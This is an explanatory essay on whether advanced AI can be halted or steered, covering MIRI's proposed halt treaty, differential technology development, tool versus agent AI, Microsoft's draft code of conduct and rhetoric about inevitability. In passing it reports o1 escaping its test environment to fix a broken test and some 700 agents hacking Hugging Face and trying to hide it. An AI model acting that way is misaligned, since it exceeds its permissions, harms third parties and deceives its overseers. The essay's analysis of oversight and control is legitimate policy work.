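Inspectors also need to know what chips are being used for. They can't always tell from outside, because some training consists largely of running a model on practice problems, which looks much like serving customers. Engineers are working on tamper-resistant mechanisms that would report how chips are used. Until these are ready, MIRI wants inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips.

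Research on algorithms is even harder to detect, since a few people can do some of it with ordinary computers. MIRI's draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and it relies on interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protection to monitor them. That is few enough people to monitor, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program with at least as many workers. Inspections and whistleblower protection would make it harder, though not impossible, to hide a program of that size again.

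A secret project would also be more dangerous under a halt than under a slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects allowed by Plan A. Under a complete halt, those open projects would stop, so even a slow secret project could eventually take the lead.

### Which countries would have to agree?

MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, developers in another country might take a couple of years to catch up. It is unclear how long anyone would then need to reach superintelligence.

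The agreement would therefore have to include countries with many large data centers and those that make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, especially Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty with China, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, and MIRI suggests copying that approach. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions. If they still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger action to disrupt the work.

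Each member would also need a reason not to cheat or leave, and the United States and China would have the most to gain from leaving because they have the most chips. MIRI's draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, but a country could therefore resume training soon after breaking the agreement. MIRI notes that if members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other members would have far more time to respond, but everyone would lose services they now use.

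### Years or decades

A halt could last several years if the United States and China agreed to it and brought in the other chip-producing countries. Better algorithms probably wouldn't undermine it in that time. Even if efficiency tripled every year, making up for a 1,000-fold shortfall in computing power would take about six years, and the shortfall under MIRI's limit is probably larger. Inspectors could concentrate on large data centers and new chips while they looked for older chips. The main difficulty would be reaching the agreement, which would have to go far beyond the talks of 2026.

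A halt lasting decades would need much more. For a 1,000-fold shortfall to last thirty years, efficiency could grow by no more than about 26% a year, far below most recent estimates for large models. Governments would have to keep research restrictions in force worldwide for a generation and hope that nobody discovered a very different way to build AI. Even if algorithms stopped improving, chips getting cheaper at 1.35-fold a year would cut the cost of a secret project 1,000-fold in 23 years, so governments would have to slow progress in chips or strictly control who could buy them.

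The agreement would also have to survive changes of government, wars and trade disputes. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The yearly risk would have to stay below about 2.3% for the agreement to have an even chance of lasting thirty years.

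## Can the form of advanced AI be chosen?

Even if nobody can hold back advanced AI for decades, people may still be able to influence what kind of AI arrives and what arrives before it. Bostrom conjectured that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability if research continues. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, he also recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this differential technological development.

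In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues describe several kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. For a coal plant, these might be chimney filters, lung disease treatments and solar panels, respectively.

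Changing the order or timing of technologies can reduce risk even if all of them are certain to arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives five years before the defense against it, with a 4% chance of disaster in each unprotected year. The chance of a disaster before the defense arrives is about 18%. If extra funding brings the defense forward by three years, the chance falls to about 8%.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. A model that finds software flaws helps both the programmers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them, so its effect depends partly on who gets it first.

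### How money steers invention

Profit influences which technologies people invent, which economists call directed technical change. In Daron Acemoglu's 2002 model, inventors choose what to improve by comparing potential earnings, which are higher for technologies that help produce expensive goods (the price effect) and for those that many people can use (the market-size effect). These effects can conflict. If few people can repair wind turbines, their work is expensive, so a tool that speeds it up is valuable, but few people would buy it. In the model, market size matters more when buyers can easily replace one kind of labor or product with another.

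Drug companies respond to market size. As the baby boomers aged, the American market for some drugs grew while the market for others shrank. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that companies introduced many more new drugs in the growing categories. Drug research didn't cause this population change, so the finding is good evidence that markets influence what people invent.

Taxes have a similar influence, sometimes by accident. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. Suppose a job costs $100 before tax whether a person or a machine does it. At rates of 25% and 5%, the person costs $125 and the machine $105. The machine would still be cheaper at $119 before tax, so companies have a reason to buy some machines that are less efficient than the workers they replace.

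Governments can also pay for research directly. Acemoglu and three other economists showed in a 2012 model of clean and dirty energy that temporary support can have a permanent effect, provided the clean technology is a close substitute for the dirty one. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a research project on the leading technology earns $120 and one on its rival earns $100, and each completed project adds $5 to the value of the next one of the same kind. Without help, everyone works on the leader. To make the rival win, a government has to pay slightly more than $20 for the first project, $15 for the second, $10 for the third and $5 for the fourth. The two technologies are then level, and a very small payment for a fifth project puts the rival ahead, after which it needs no more help. The total is a little over $50.

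If the government waits until companies have completed ten more projects with the leading technology, the gap is $70 and closing it costs about $525. Because of this path dependence, steering is much cheaper early on, but that is also when people know least about which technology deserves support.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the direction of technology has usually reflected the interests of whoever had the power to choose it. They criticize automation that replaces workers while saving little, such as self-checkout machines, which leave customers to do the cashier's job. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson makes a related argument about AI by imagining an inventor in ancient Greece who automates every job of the time. Nobody would have to work, but people would still have clay pots and horse-drawn carts, because most later progress came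 from doing things nobody had done before. He also worries that workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it the chance to change the direction of technology later.

### The case against a choice

Barnett and colleagues call the decision between tools that assist workers and agents that replace them a "false choice". They compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the vacuum is, somebody has to be in the room to use it. A factory could make a thousand robots, which could clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners. They accept that AI will assist people while its abilities are limited, but expect full replacement to be more competitive in the long run.

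The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had already made a more general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent also carries it out. Gwern argues on economic grounds that relying on human judgment adds delay as well as cost. If human approval takes up half the time in a stock-trading system, even infinitely fast software can't make the system more than twice as fast. A firm that lets its software trade without approval can therefore outcompete one that requires it.

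Gwern also cites the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, sometimes just a misclick. So people clearly improved the computer's play for only about a decade.

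But most jobs, unlike chess, don't have fixed rules and a clear winner. A patient may want a doctor to explain a diagnosis, and a court may want someone to hold responsible for it. Laws can also keep people involved. Large passenger jets still carry two pilots, though autopilots have long been able to do most of the flying. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

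Gwern also argues that agents learn better than pure tools, because they can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse. But this assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and a buyer may care more about the harm from a wrong action than about a small gain in ability.

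Language models weaken this argument because they acquire much of their knowledge by predicting fixed text, so a system can learn a great deal without acting. But they also strengthen the case against tools, because developers can fairly easily turn the same model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions and training it on tasks. Anyone who restricts a model to giving advice is therefore relying on every user not to turn it into an agent.

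Developers may not have full control over the result either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training models to be more effective also makes them more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. OpenAI had trained o1 by rewarding it for solving hard problems, so the example is better evidence about that kind of training than about models that only predict.

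### Other designs

Drago thinks AI that assists people could compete for a long time, and that automation will create demand for assistive AI because workers who fear replacement will pay for anything that keeps them employable. He compares this to fast food helping to sell weight-loss drugs. Individual workers outnumber large employers, and he expects workers' purchases to give developers faster feedback and lower costs. He also proposes personal AI systems trained on what one person knows, cheap models that small businesses run themselves, and narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

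These customers may disappear if automation comes first, because people who have lost their wages can't buy much, so Drago wants to start now. Progress on assistance could also speed up replacement unless the worker controls the data. A tool that helps an accountant all day also records how she does her job, and a company that wants to automate the job could use that record.

Drago also hopes that talented people will change the direction of AI by choosing what to work on. He points out that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, which suggests that few people can improve the best models. This scarcity gave researchers a lot of influence in 2025, but they probably have less now that AI agents do part of the research.

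In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler pictured advanced AI as a large collection of specialized services, including services that design new services, with no single system pursuing goals of its own. Together, the services could do anything one general agent could, but people could inspect each one and give it only the information and resources it needed.

Developers have adopted part of this structure and now often divide a large job among many AI agents, each with its own instructions. But the agents are usually copies of the same few general models, so one flaw could affect every service at once. A group of agents can also cause harm that no single agent would. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and sometimes tried to hide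 what they had done.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and would remove agency altogether. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Its answers would reflect uncertainty when several theories fitted the data. People could use it for research or to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the agent would have to stop if that chance was too high.

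Someone could still ask such a system which action would best achieve a goal, then have other software carry it out. So the proposal would give careful developers a safer design but wouldn't stop careless ones. But if the system is used to supervise agents, it doesn't have to outcompete them, and companies could have their own reasons to buy it. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, started in 2025 with about $30 million, far less than the largest companies spend on agents.

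### The test case of solar power

Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy. In 1976 solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 2019 dollars. By 2019, according to Our World in Data, they cost 38 cents. Over that period each doubling of total output came with a fall in price of about 20%, a pattern known as a learning curve. If a panel costs c at the start, then after d doublings it costs

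c × 0.8^d

Ten doublings would cut the price to about 11% of its starting level. Subsidies are powerful early on because a small industry can double quickly. Going from 1 gigawatt to 2 requires only 1 more gigawatt of panels, but going from 500 to 1,000 requires 500.

Governments paid for many of the early doublings. In 2000 Germany began requiring grid companies to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what households then paid for power. German solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to about 18 in 2010. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built large factories to supply this and similar markets, and Chinese subsidies also helped. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from 41.7 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to 4.3 cents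 in 2024.

The learning curve doesn't show that subsidies caused the whole fall in price, because lower prices also lead people to buy more panels. In a 2018 study of the causes, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik found that public and private research contributed most between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories became almost as important after 2001. But they also found that policies that enlarged the market played a key role, because a growing market encouraged companies to do research and build those factories.

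Governments did change which energy technology was cheap, but the change was slow and expensive. By the mid-2010s, German customers were paying more than €20 billion a year in surcharges for renewable power. Drago says renewables now provide close to half of all electricity. The research group Ember puts their share at 32% of the world's electricity in 2024, including 14 percentage points from hydropower.

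### Does AI have a comparable substitute?

Solar power had an advantage that assistive AI lacks. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel runs a refrigerator as well as one from coal, so customers switch if the price and supply are right. For an employer, an AI assistant and an AI replacement are not interchangeable. If an assistant doubles the output of a worker who costs $60,000 a year, the employer still pays that $60,000, while a replacement that does the same work for $10,000 saves most of it. Lowering the assistant's price can't close this gap, because the employer would owe the wage even if the assistant were free.

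The comparison works better where people add something that buyers value, or where mistakes are serious enough that someone must check the work. It also works for narrow problems. A drug company that needs to know a protein's shape has no reason to prefer a general agent if a specialized program gives a better answer. But it may still want an agent to decide which proteins to study and to run the program.

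Renewables are also an imperfect example because the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any previous year, despite their enormous growth. Their partial success was still worthwhile, since replacing any amount of coal with solar power does some good. Assistive AI could likewise preserve many jobs even while other companies automate theirs. But partial success would not be enough to stop a single dangerous agent, so Drago's strategy is much more promising for protecting workers than for preventing a catastrophe.

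### Apollo and technologies without customers

A government can develop a technology that has no ordinary market, as the United States did with the Apollo program. No company would have paid for the program, because almost nobody was willing to buy a trip to the Moon. In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a person there within the decade. At the peak, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending, and about 400,000 people worked on the program. Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

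Apollo also helped create a market for integrated circuits, the first chips. They were too expensive for most customers, but engineers building spacecraft and missiles needed small, light electronics. Figures collected by the economist John Tilton show how quickly this changed.

| Year | Average price of an integrated circuit | Share bought by the US military and space programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $50.00 | 100% |
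| 1965 | $8.33 | 72% |
| 1968 | $2.33 | 37% |

Missiles also used many of these chips, so Apollo doesn't deserve all the credit. Private buyers took over the chip market as prices fell, but they never took over funding Moon landings, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A government could probably pay for a Scientist AI in the same way, and might get it years before any company would build one. People would keep using it only if it became useful enough to sell or governments kept paying for it.

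Apollo also sped up one technology without trying to hold another back. A government could just as easily spend the money on autonomous agents, and one that fears a rival may well do so.

### What people have been buying

So far, buyers have wanted both assistance and agents. Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models into two groups. In automation, the user hands over a task, and in augmentation the user works on it with Claude or learns from it. The company's Economic Index reports give these shares for its chat service:

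| Period | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

There is no steady trend here. But businesses that connected Claude to their own software used it very differently, and 77% of their use in August 2025 was automation. That fits Mechanize's argument, since a company builds such a connection largely so that nobody has to type each request. The data cover only one developer, and people can hand over a task without losing their job, as when a lawyer delegates a translation.

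Sales suggest that customers want agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within about six months of its general release in 2025. Many of its users are programmers who supervise it, so it assists people while also taking over tasks. The effect of AI on jobs may depend on which it mostly does. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. The decline was in jobs where AI mostly automated tasks, and they found no similar decline where it mostly assisted people. Other changes in hiring could explain part of this, but the finding suggests that the form of AI matters to workers long before advanced AI arrives.

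In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that competition and the pursuit of growth push developers in a dangerous direction. They propose treating AI as a commons and favoring tools that increase people's autonomy over agentic AI. Their proposal relies on post-growth economics, which rejects rising national income as a goal for wealthy countries. If they are right about the incentives, changing the whole economy would work better than asking companies to hold back, but it would be far harder than changing a tax rate or paying for a rival technology.

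### What Microsoft's code would cost

Microsoft has said that it will accept some competitive disadvantage to keep people in control. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported, when the team was formed, that the company would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that mostly specialize in particular domains and have limited autonomy. Microsoft AI's head, Mustafa Suleyman, also promised to stop developing any system that might escape human control. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he calls this "a novel position in the industry".

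In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own MAI models. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and BNN Bloomberg reports that it must treat any violation of the code as a failure. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. A model working autonomously must have an agreed stopping point and can't continue past it without new permission. Gibson (2026) adds in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the same limits apply to any AI systems a model delegates work to.

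The stopping points would slow the work. Suppose an agent needs ten hours for a job and stops four times for permission, waiting an hour each time. The job takes 14 hours, or 40% longer. If a better agent needs only five hours of work but waits just as long, the job takes nine hours, or 80% longer. Human control therefore adds proportionally more time as agents get faster, as Gwern's argument implies. A customer can reduce the lost time by giving the agent other work while it waits, or by agreeing on fewer stopping points.

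Refusing to break the rules would also mean finishing fewer jobs. Suppose a rival's agent completes 90 jobs out of 100, Microsoft's completes 85, and each completed job is worth $100. Microsoft's customer then gets $500 less per 100 jobs. But if the rival's agent also causes an extra $50,000 accident once in every 10,000 jobs, those accidents cost an average of $500 per 100 jobs, and the two agents are equally good. If accidents are more common or more expensive than this, the cautious agent is the better purchase.

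This assumes that the customer pays for the accident. If the damage falls on others, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers, the customer may still prefer the reckless agent. Courts and legislators could change that by making developers or their customers pay for the harm their agents cause. Reckless agents would then be more expensive, which would influence what kind of AI gets built without courts or legislators having to specify a design.

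The draft doesn't yet show whether Microsoft will bear these costs. Hennis reports that Microsoft was not using the draft to train models in September, and that a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. The draft also doesn't cover other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so a customer who finds an MAI model too restrictive could choose one of those and remain a Microsoft customer. This makes the code cheaper for Microsoft to adopt, but also limits how far it can change the kind of AI people use.

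Suleyman told Reuters that after the Hugging Face attack it was time for the leading AI companies to coordinate. A common rule would remove much of the disadvantage, but only if it also covered foreign developers and models that anyone can download.

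## Does calling AI inevitable help to make it so?

People will find it hard to agree on the kind of common rule Suleyman wants if they all expect it to fail. In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who later collected cases of multiple discovery, used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because customers hear it is failing and all withdraw their money. The belief that advanced AI is inevitable might work similarly. Investors fund what they expect to succeed, researchers work on what gets funded, and legislators rarely spend months on a bill they think can't work.

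Whether such a belief changes what developers do depends on the game they are playing. In the stag hunt described earlier, each developer does best to hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its rival will. Suppose two developers both put that chance at 60% and hold back. Then confident speeches about inevitability lower both estimates to 40%. Both developers now race, and each takes the other's racing as proof that the speeches were right, although chips and algorithms have not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does.

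*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. The paper traces disputes about AI's future to questions that technical knowledge alone can't settle, such as how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil thinks it will, while his critic Theodore Modis expects growth to follow an S-shaped curve and flatten out. The two curves look much the same early on. Modis's method is also unreliable. In 2005 he used an S-curve to forecast that internet use would level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

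Fisher and Severini also suspect that people can mistake beliefs about AI for evidence. In 2014 Bostrom based his expectations about human-level AI on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organized. People who attend such conferences probably take the prospect more seriously than most computer scientists do.

The atomic bomb is a partial example of a self-fulfilling belief. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other physicists urged the United States to begin research because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Their fear was reasonable, but by the end of 1944 American investigators had learned that the German project was nowhere near a bomb. The American project, which that fear had started, continued anyway.

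Belief in AI can attract money and people, but those people may still not know how to build what was promised. In the 1980s, worry about Japan and hopes for new weapons led the US government to spend a billion dollars on AI through its Strategic Computing Initiative. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, describes the initiative as a failure even on its own terms.

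### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined whether lawmakers believed AI was inevitable. Leach sorted passages by theme from about 15 hours of testimony at six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often assumed that AI would bring huge benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it. Some senators adopted these assumptions.

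William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI to a gold rush and said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He said this at a hearing where two of the witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause.

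Dally and Blumenthal were making different claims. Dally was referring to published algorithms, which nobody can withdraw. Blumenthal predicted what companies and politicians would do, and he was right, since no pause followed. Leach also finds the assumption in Sam Altman's testimony, while acknowledging that Altman never states it.

Leach argues that belief in inevitability kept senators from considering laws that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Altman recommended at the first hearing that the government license the most capable models. In September 2023, less than two months after Blumenthal dismissed a pause, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system. The proposal did not become law, but it shows that someone who thinks a pause won't happen may still want strict rules.

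Leach sees a contradiction in witnesses who called AI unstoppable and also warned that regulation could stifle it. Both claims could be true if a strict American law drove development abroad without ending it. Even then, the law would affect who builds AI and when.

The study is good evidence of what people said, but it can't show what effect their words had. Leach doesn't count how often each assumption came up or compare these hearings with others where nobody called AI inevitable. The senators might have acted the same way if they had never heard the claim.

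### Manifestos and national strategies

Studies of other political texts have the same limitation. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text from each of three camps: MIRI's warning about superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that focuses on AI's present harms to marginalized people. They conclude that all three are deterministic.

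The word "inevitable" only loosely fits the views of MIRI, DAIR and Andreessen. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments stop AI development, and hopes to persuade them with that warning. DAIR argues that people can refuse to build harmful systems. Andreessen comes closest to determinism, but he also urges people to build, which would be unnecessary if progress were automatic.

Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. They describe a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that this creates "lock-in", because governments that have invested in a promise want a return on it.

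The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about companies. It says that the promise that human-level AI is always close keeps investors paying for data centers, and that governments can excuse inaction with the idea that if one company doesn't build it, another will. But the institute also says that the Biden and Trump administrations both worked hard to push American companies ahead. Governments have little reason to subsidize something that will happen anyway, so both administrations presumably thought it was still undecided who would lead.

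### Experiments on nearby beliefs

In a direct test, researchers would tell a random half of a sample that nobody can stop AI and the other half that people can, then compare the two groups' support for regulation. The experiments below used a similar method but changed other beliefs.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Some read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, some read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and others read both messages or neither. They then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.59 after the hopeful message and 2.41 after the frightening one, a small but statistically significant difference. The gap was larger when pictures accompanied the messages. Support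 was 2.70 among people who saw the hopeful message with images of Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who saw the frightening one with movie villains.

Neither message alone made a significant difference compared with the group that read no message, whose average was 2.50. The messages may still have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect reliably. It had around 500 people in each group, and would have needed about 1,600 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 points.

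*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a later experiment with 2,142 participants, in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulating AI. So short messages can change people's views on AI policy, at least for a while. But a message that AI is unstoppable could work differently from one about its benefits or dangers. It might reduce support for a ban by making the ban seem pointless, or increase support by alarming people.

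FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) examines beliefs closer to the idea that AI is inevitable. Its *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023, and six focus groups with 36 people in total. In the surveys, explaining the work people do at every stage of building AI made participants less likely to think that AI runs without humans. In the focus groups, people who read that AI is not conscious stopped describing it as an outside force taking over society and began describing it as something humans can control.

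This may not make people want more regulation. The FrameWorks Institute reports that the same statement seemed to reassure participants who had feared an AI takeover. Believing that people can control AI might therefore make rules seem more practical but also less urgent.

### What polls can and can't tell us

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% said AI was moving too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In a June survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United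 States to lead the world in AI.

Support for stopping AI depends on which kind of AI people are asked about. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll about superhuman AI by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% thought it should never be developed, or not until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

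These polls don't measure whether people think anyone can stop AI. Researchers often measure support for restrictions instead. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to predict support for slowing or banning advanced AI from people's trust in institutions and the risks they see.

The closest polling is about confidence in the government. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports Fox News polls in which 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in January 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Yet 8 in 10 voters in another Fox News poll favored careful development over a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). If both results hold for the same voters, at least 44%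 favor caution without being confident that the government can regulate AI properly.

People can therefore doubt the government and still want restraint, but the doubt may keep them from acting. Someone might tell a pollster that AI should slow down but never write to a senator because writing seems useless. The belief that AI is inevitable may also matter more among officials and executives, who are few enough for a change of mind to affect policy directly.

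### A convenient claim can be true

Calling AI inevitable can be good for business because it reassures investors, discourages regulators and makes it easier to hire engineers who have doubts. But a claim that serves the speaker's interests can still be true.

The speaker's interests affect how much we can learn from the statement. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is inevitable, and that AI executives would say it is 95% of the time if that were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing an executive say so should then raise our estimate only to about 51%. If an independent expert would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, hearing it from the expert should raise our estimate to 80%. The executive's statement is very weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. Vinge, who had no AI company to promote and feared the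 result, is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

People may also call AI inevitable because they recognize the incentives to build it. In that case, the expected profits cause both the talk and the development, and less talk would change little. To show that the belief has its own effect, critics would need cases where people changed their minds about inevitability while the incentives stayed the same.

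A self-fulfilling belief also becomes accurate once enough people hold it, but that doesn't mean they could never have done anything else.

### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Some people use the claim to justify working on a technology they think is dangerous. Philosophers have long discussed this kind of argument. In Bernard Williams's 1973 example, a chemist named George needs work and could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly.

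Whether somebody else would build the same AI depends on the evidence about competing developers discussed earlier. But even if somebody would, one developer's decision may affect the chance of a disaster. In the earlier example, when one of twenty independent developers withdrew, the chance that anyone built advanced AI fell by about 1.9 percentage points. If advanced AI had a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, this reduction would save about 15 million lives on average, even though it is too small to change what we expect to happen.

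An act can also change when something happens without changing whether it happens. Suppose 1,000 equally productive researchers need a year to finish a model. If one leaves and nobody takes the job, the others finish it about nine hours later. If the company hires a replacement who is 90% as productive, the delay is less than an hour. A researcher in this position can reasonably say that leaving would make almost no difference.

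But all 1,000 researchers can say this, and if they all left, the project would stop. The philosopher Jonathan Glover made the same point in 1975 with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later the bandits feel guilty, so each instead takes one bean from every villager. No bandit now does noticeable harm to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry.

People are responsible for what they do even if someone else would have done it in their place. If a thief takes an unlocked bicycle that a second thief was about to take, the first thief may have caused less harm, since the owner would have lost the bicycle anyway, but is still responsible for the theft. Similarly, developers who knowingly take an unacceptable risk with other people's lives can't excuse themselves just by saying that a competitor would have taken the same risk.

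However, building AI is not obviously wrong in the way theft is. If the only objection is that it leads to bad results, it matters a great deal whether refusing would prevent them. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, would probably tell George to take the job and work slowly. Williams thought this overlooked the importance of George spending his life on a project he despises.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in real life. He joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one. His departure didn't stop or noticeably delay the project. But his reason for taking part had gone, and he didn't accept that the work should continue merely because others were continuing it.

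A stronger version of the argument is that someone worse will build AI if a careful developer doesn't. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if only careless developers compete. A careful developer that joins them has a 50% chance of finishing first, in which case the risk is only 10%. If the others behaved as before, the overall risk would fall to 15%. But the new competition might make them hurry. If the risk when one of them finished first rose above 30%, the careful developer would have made the world more dangerous by joining, even though its own system was safer.

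A developer that would stop if its rivals did can also say so publicly, name the rivals and explain how it would check that they had stopped. It would lose little if they refused, and its statement would make each of them more confident that holding back could work. By October 2026, as Ortutay and Sanders report, leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A company that would reject even a verified agreement with all its rivals to stop can't honestly say it is continuing because they are.
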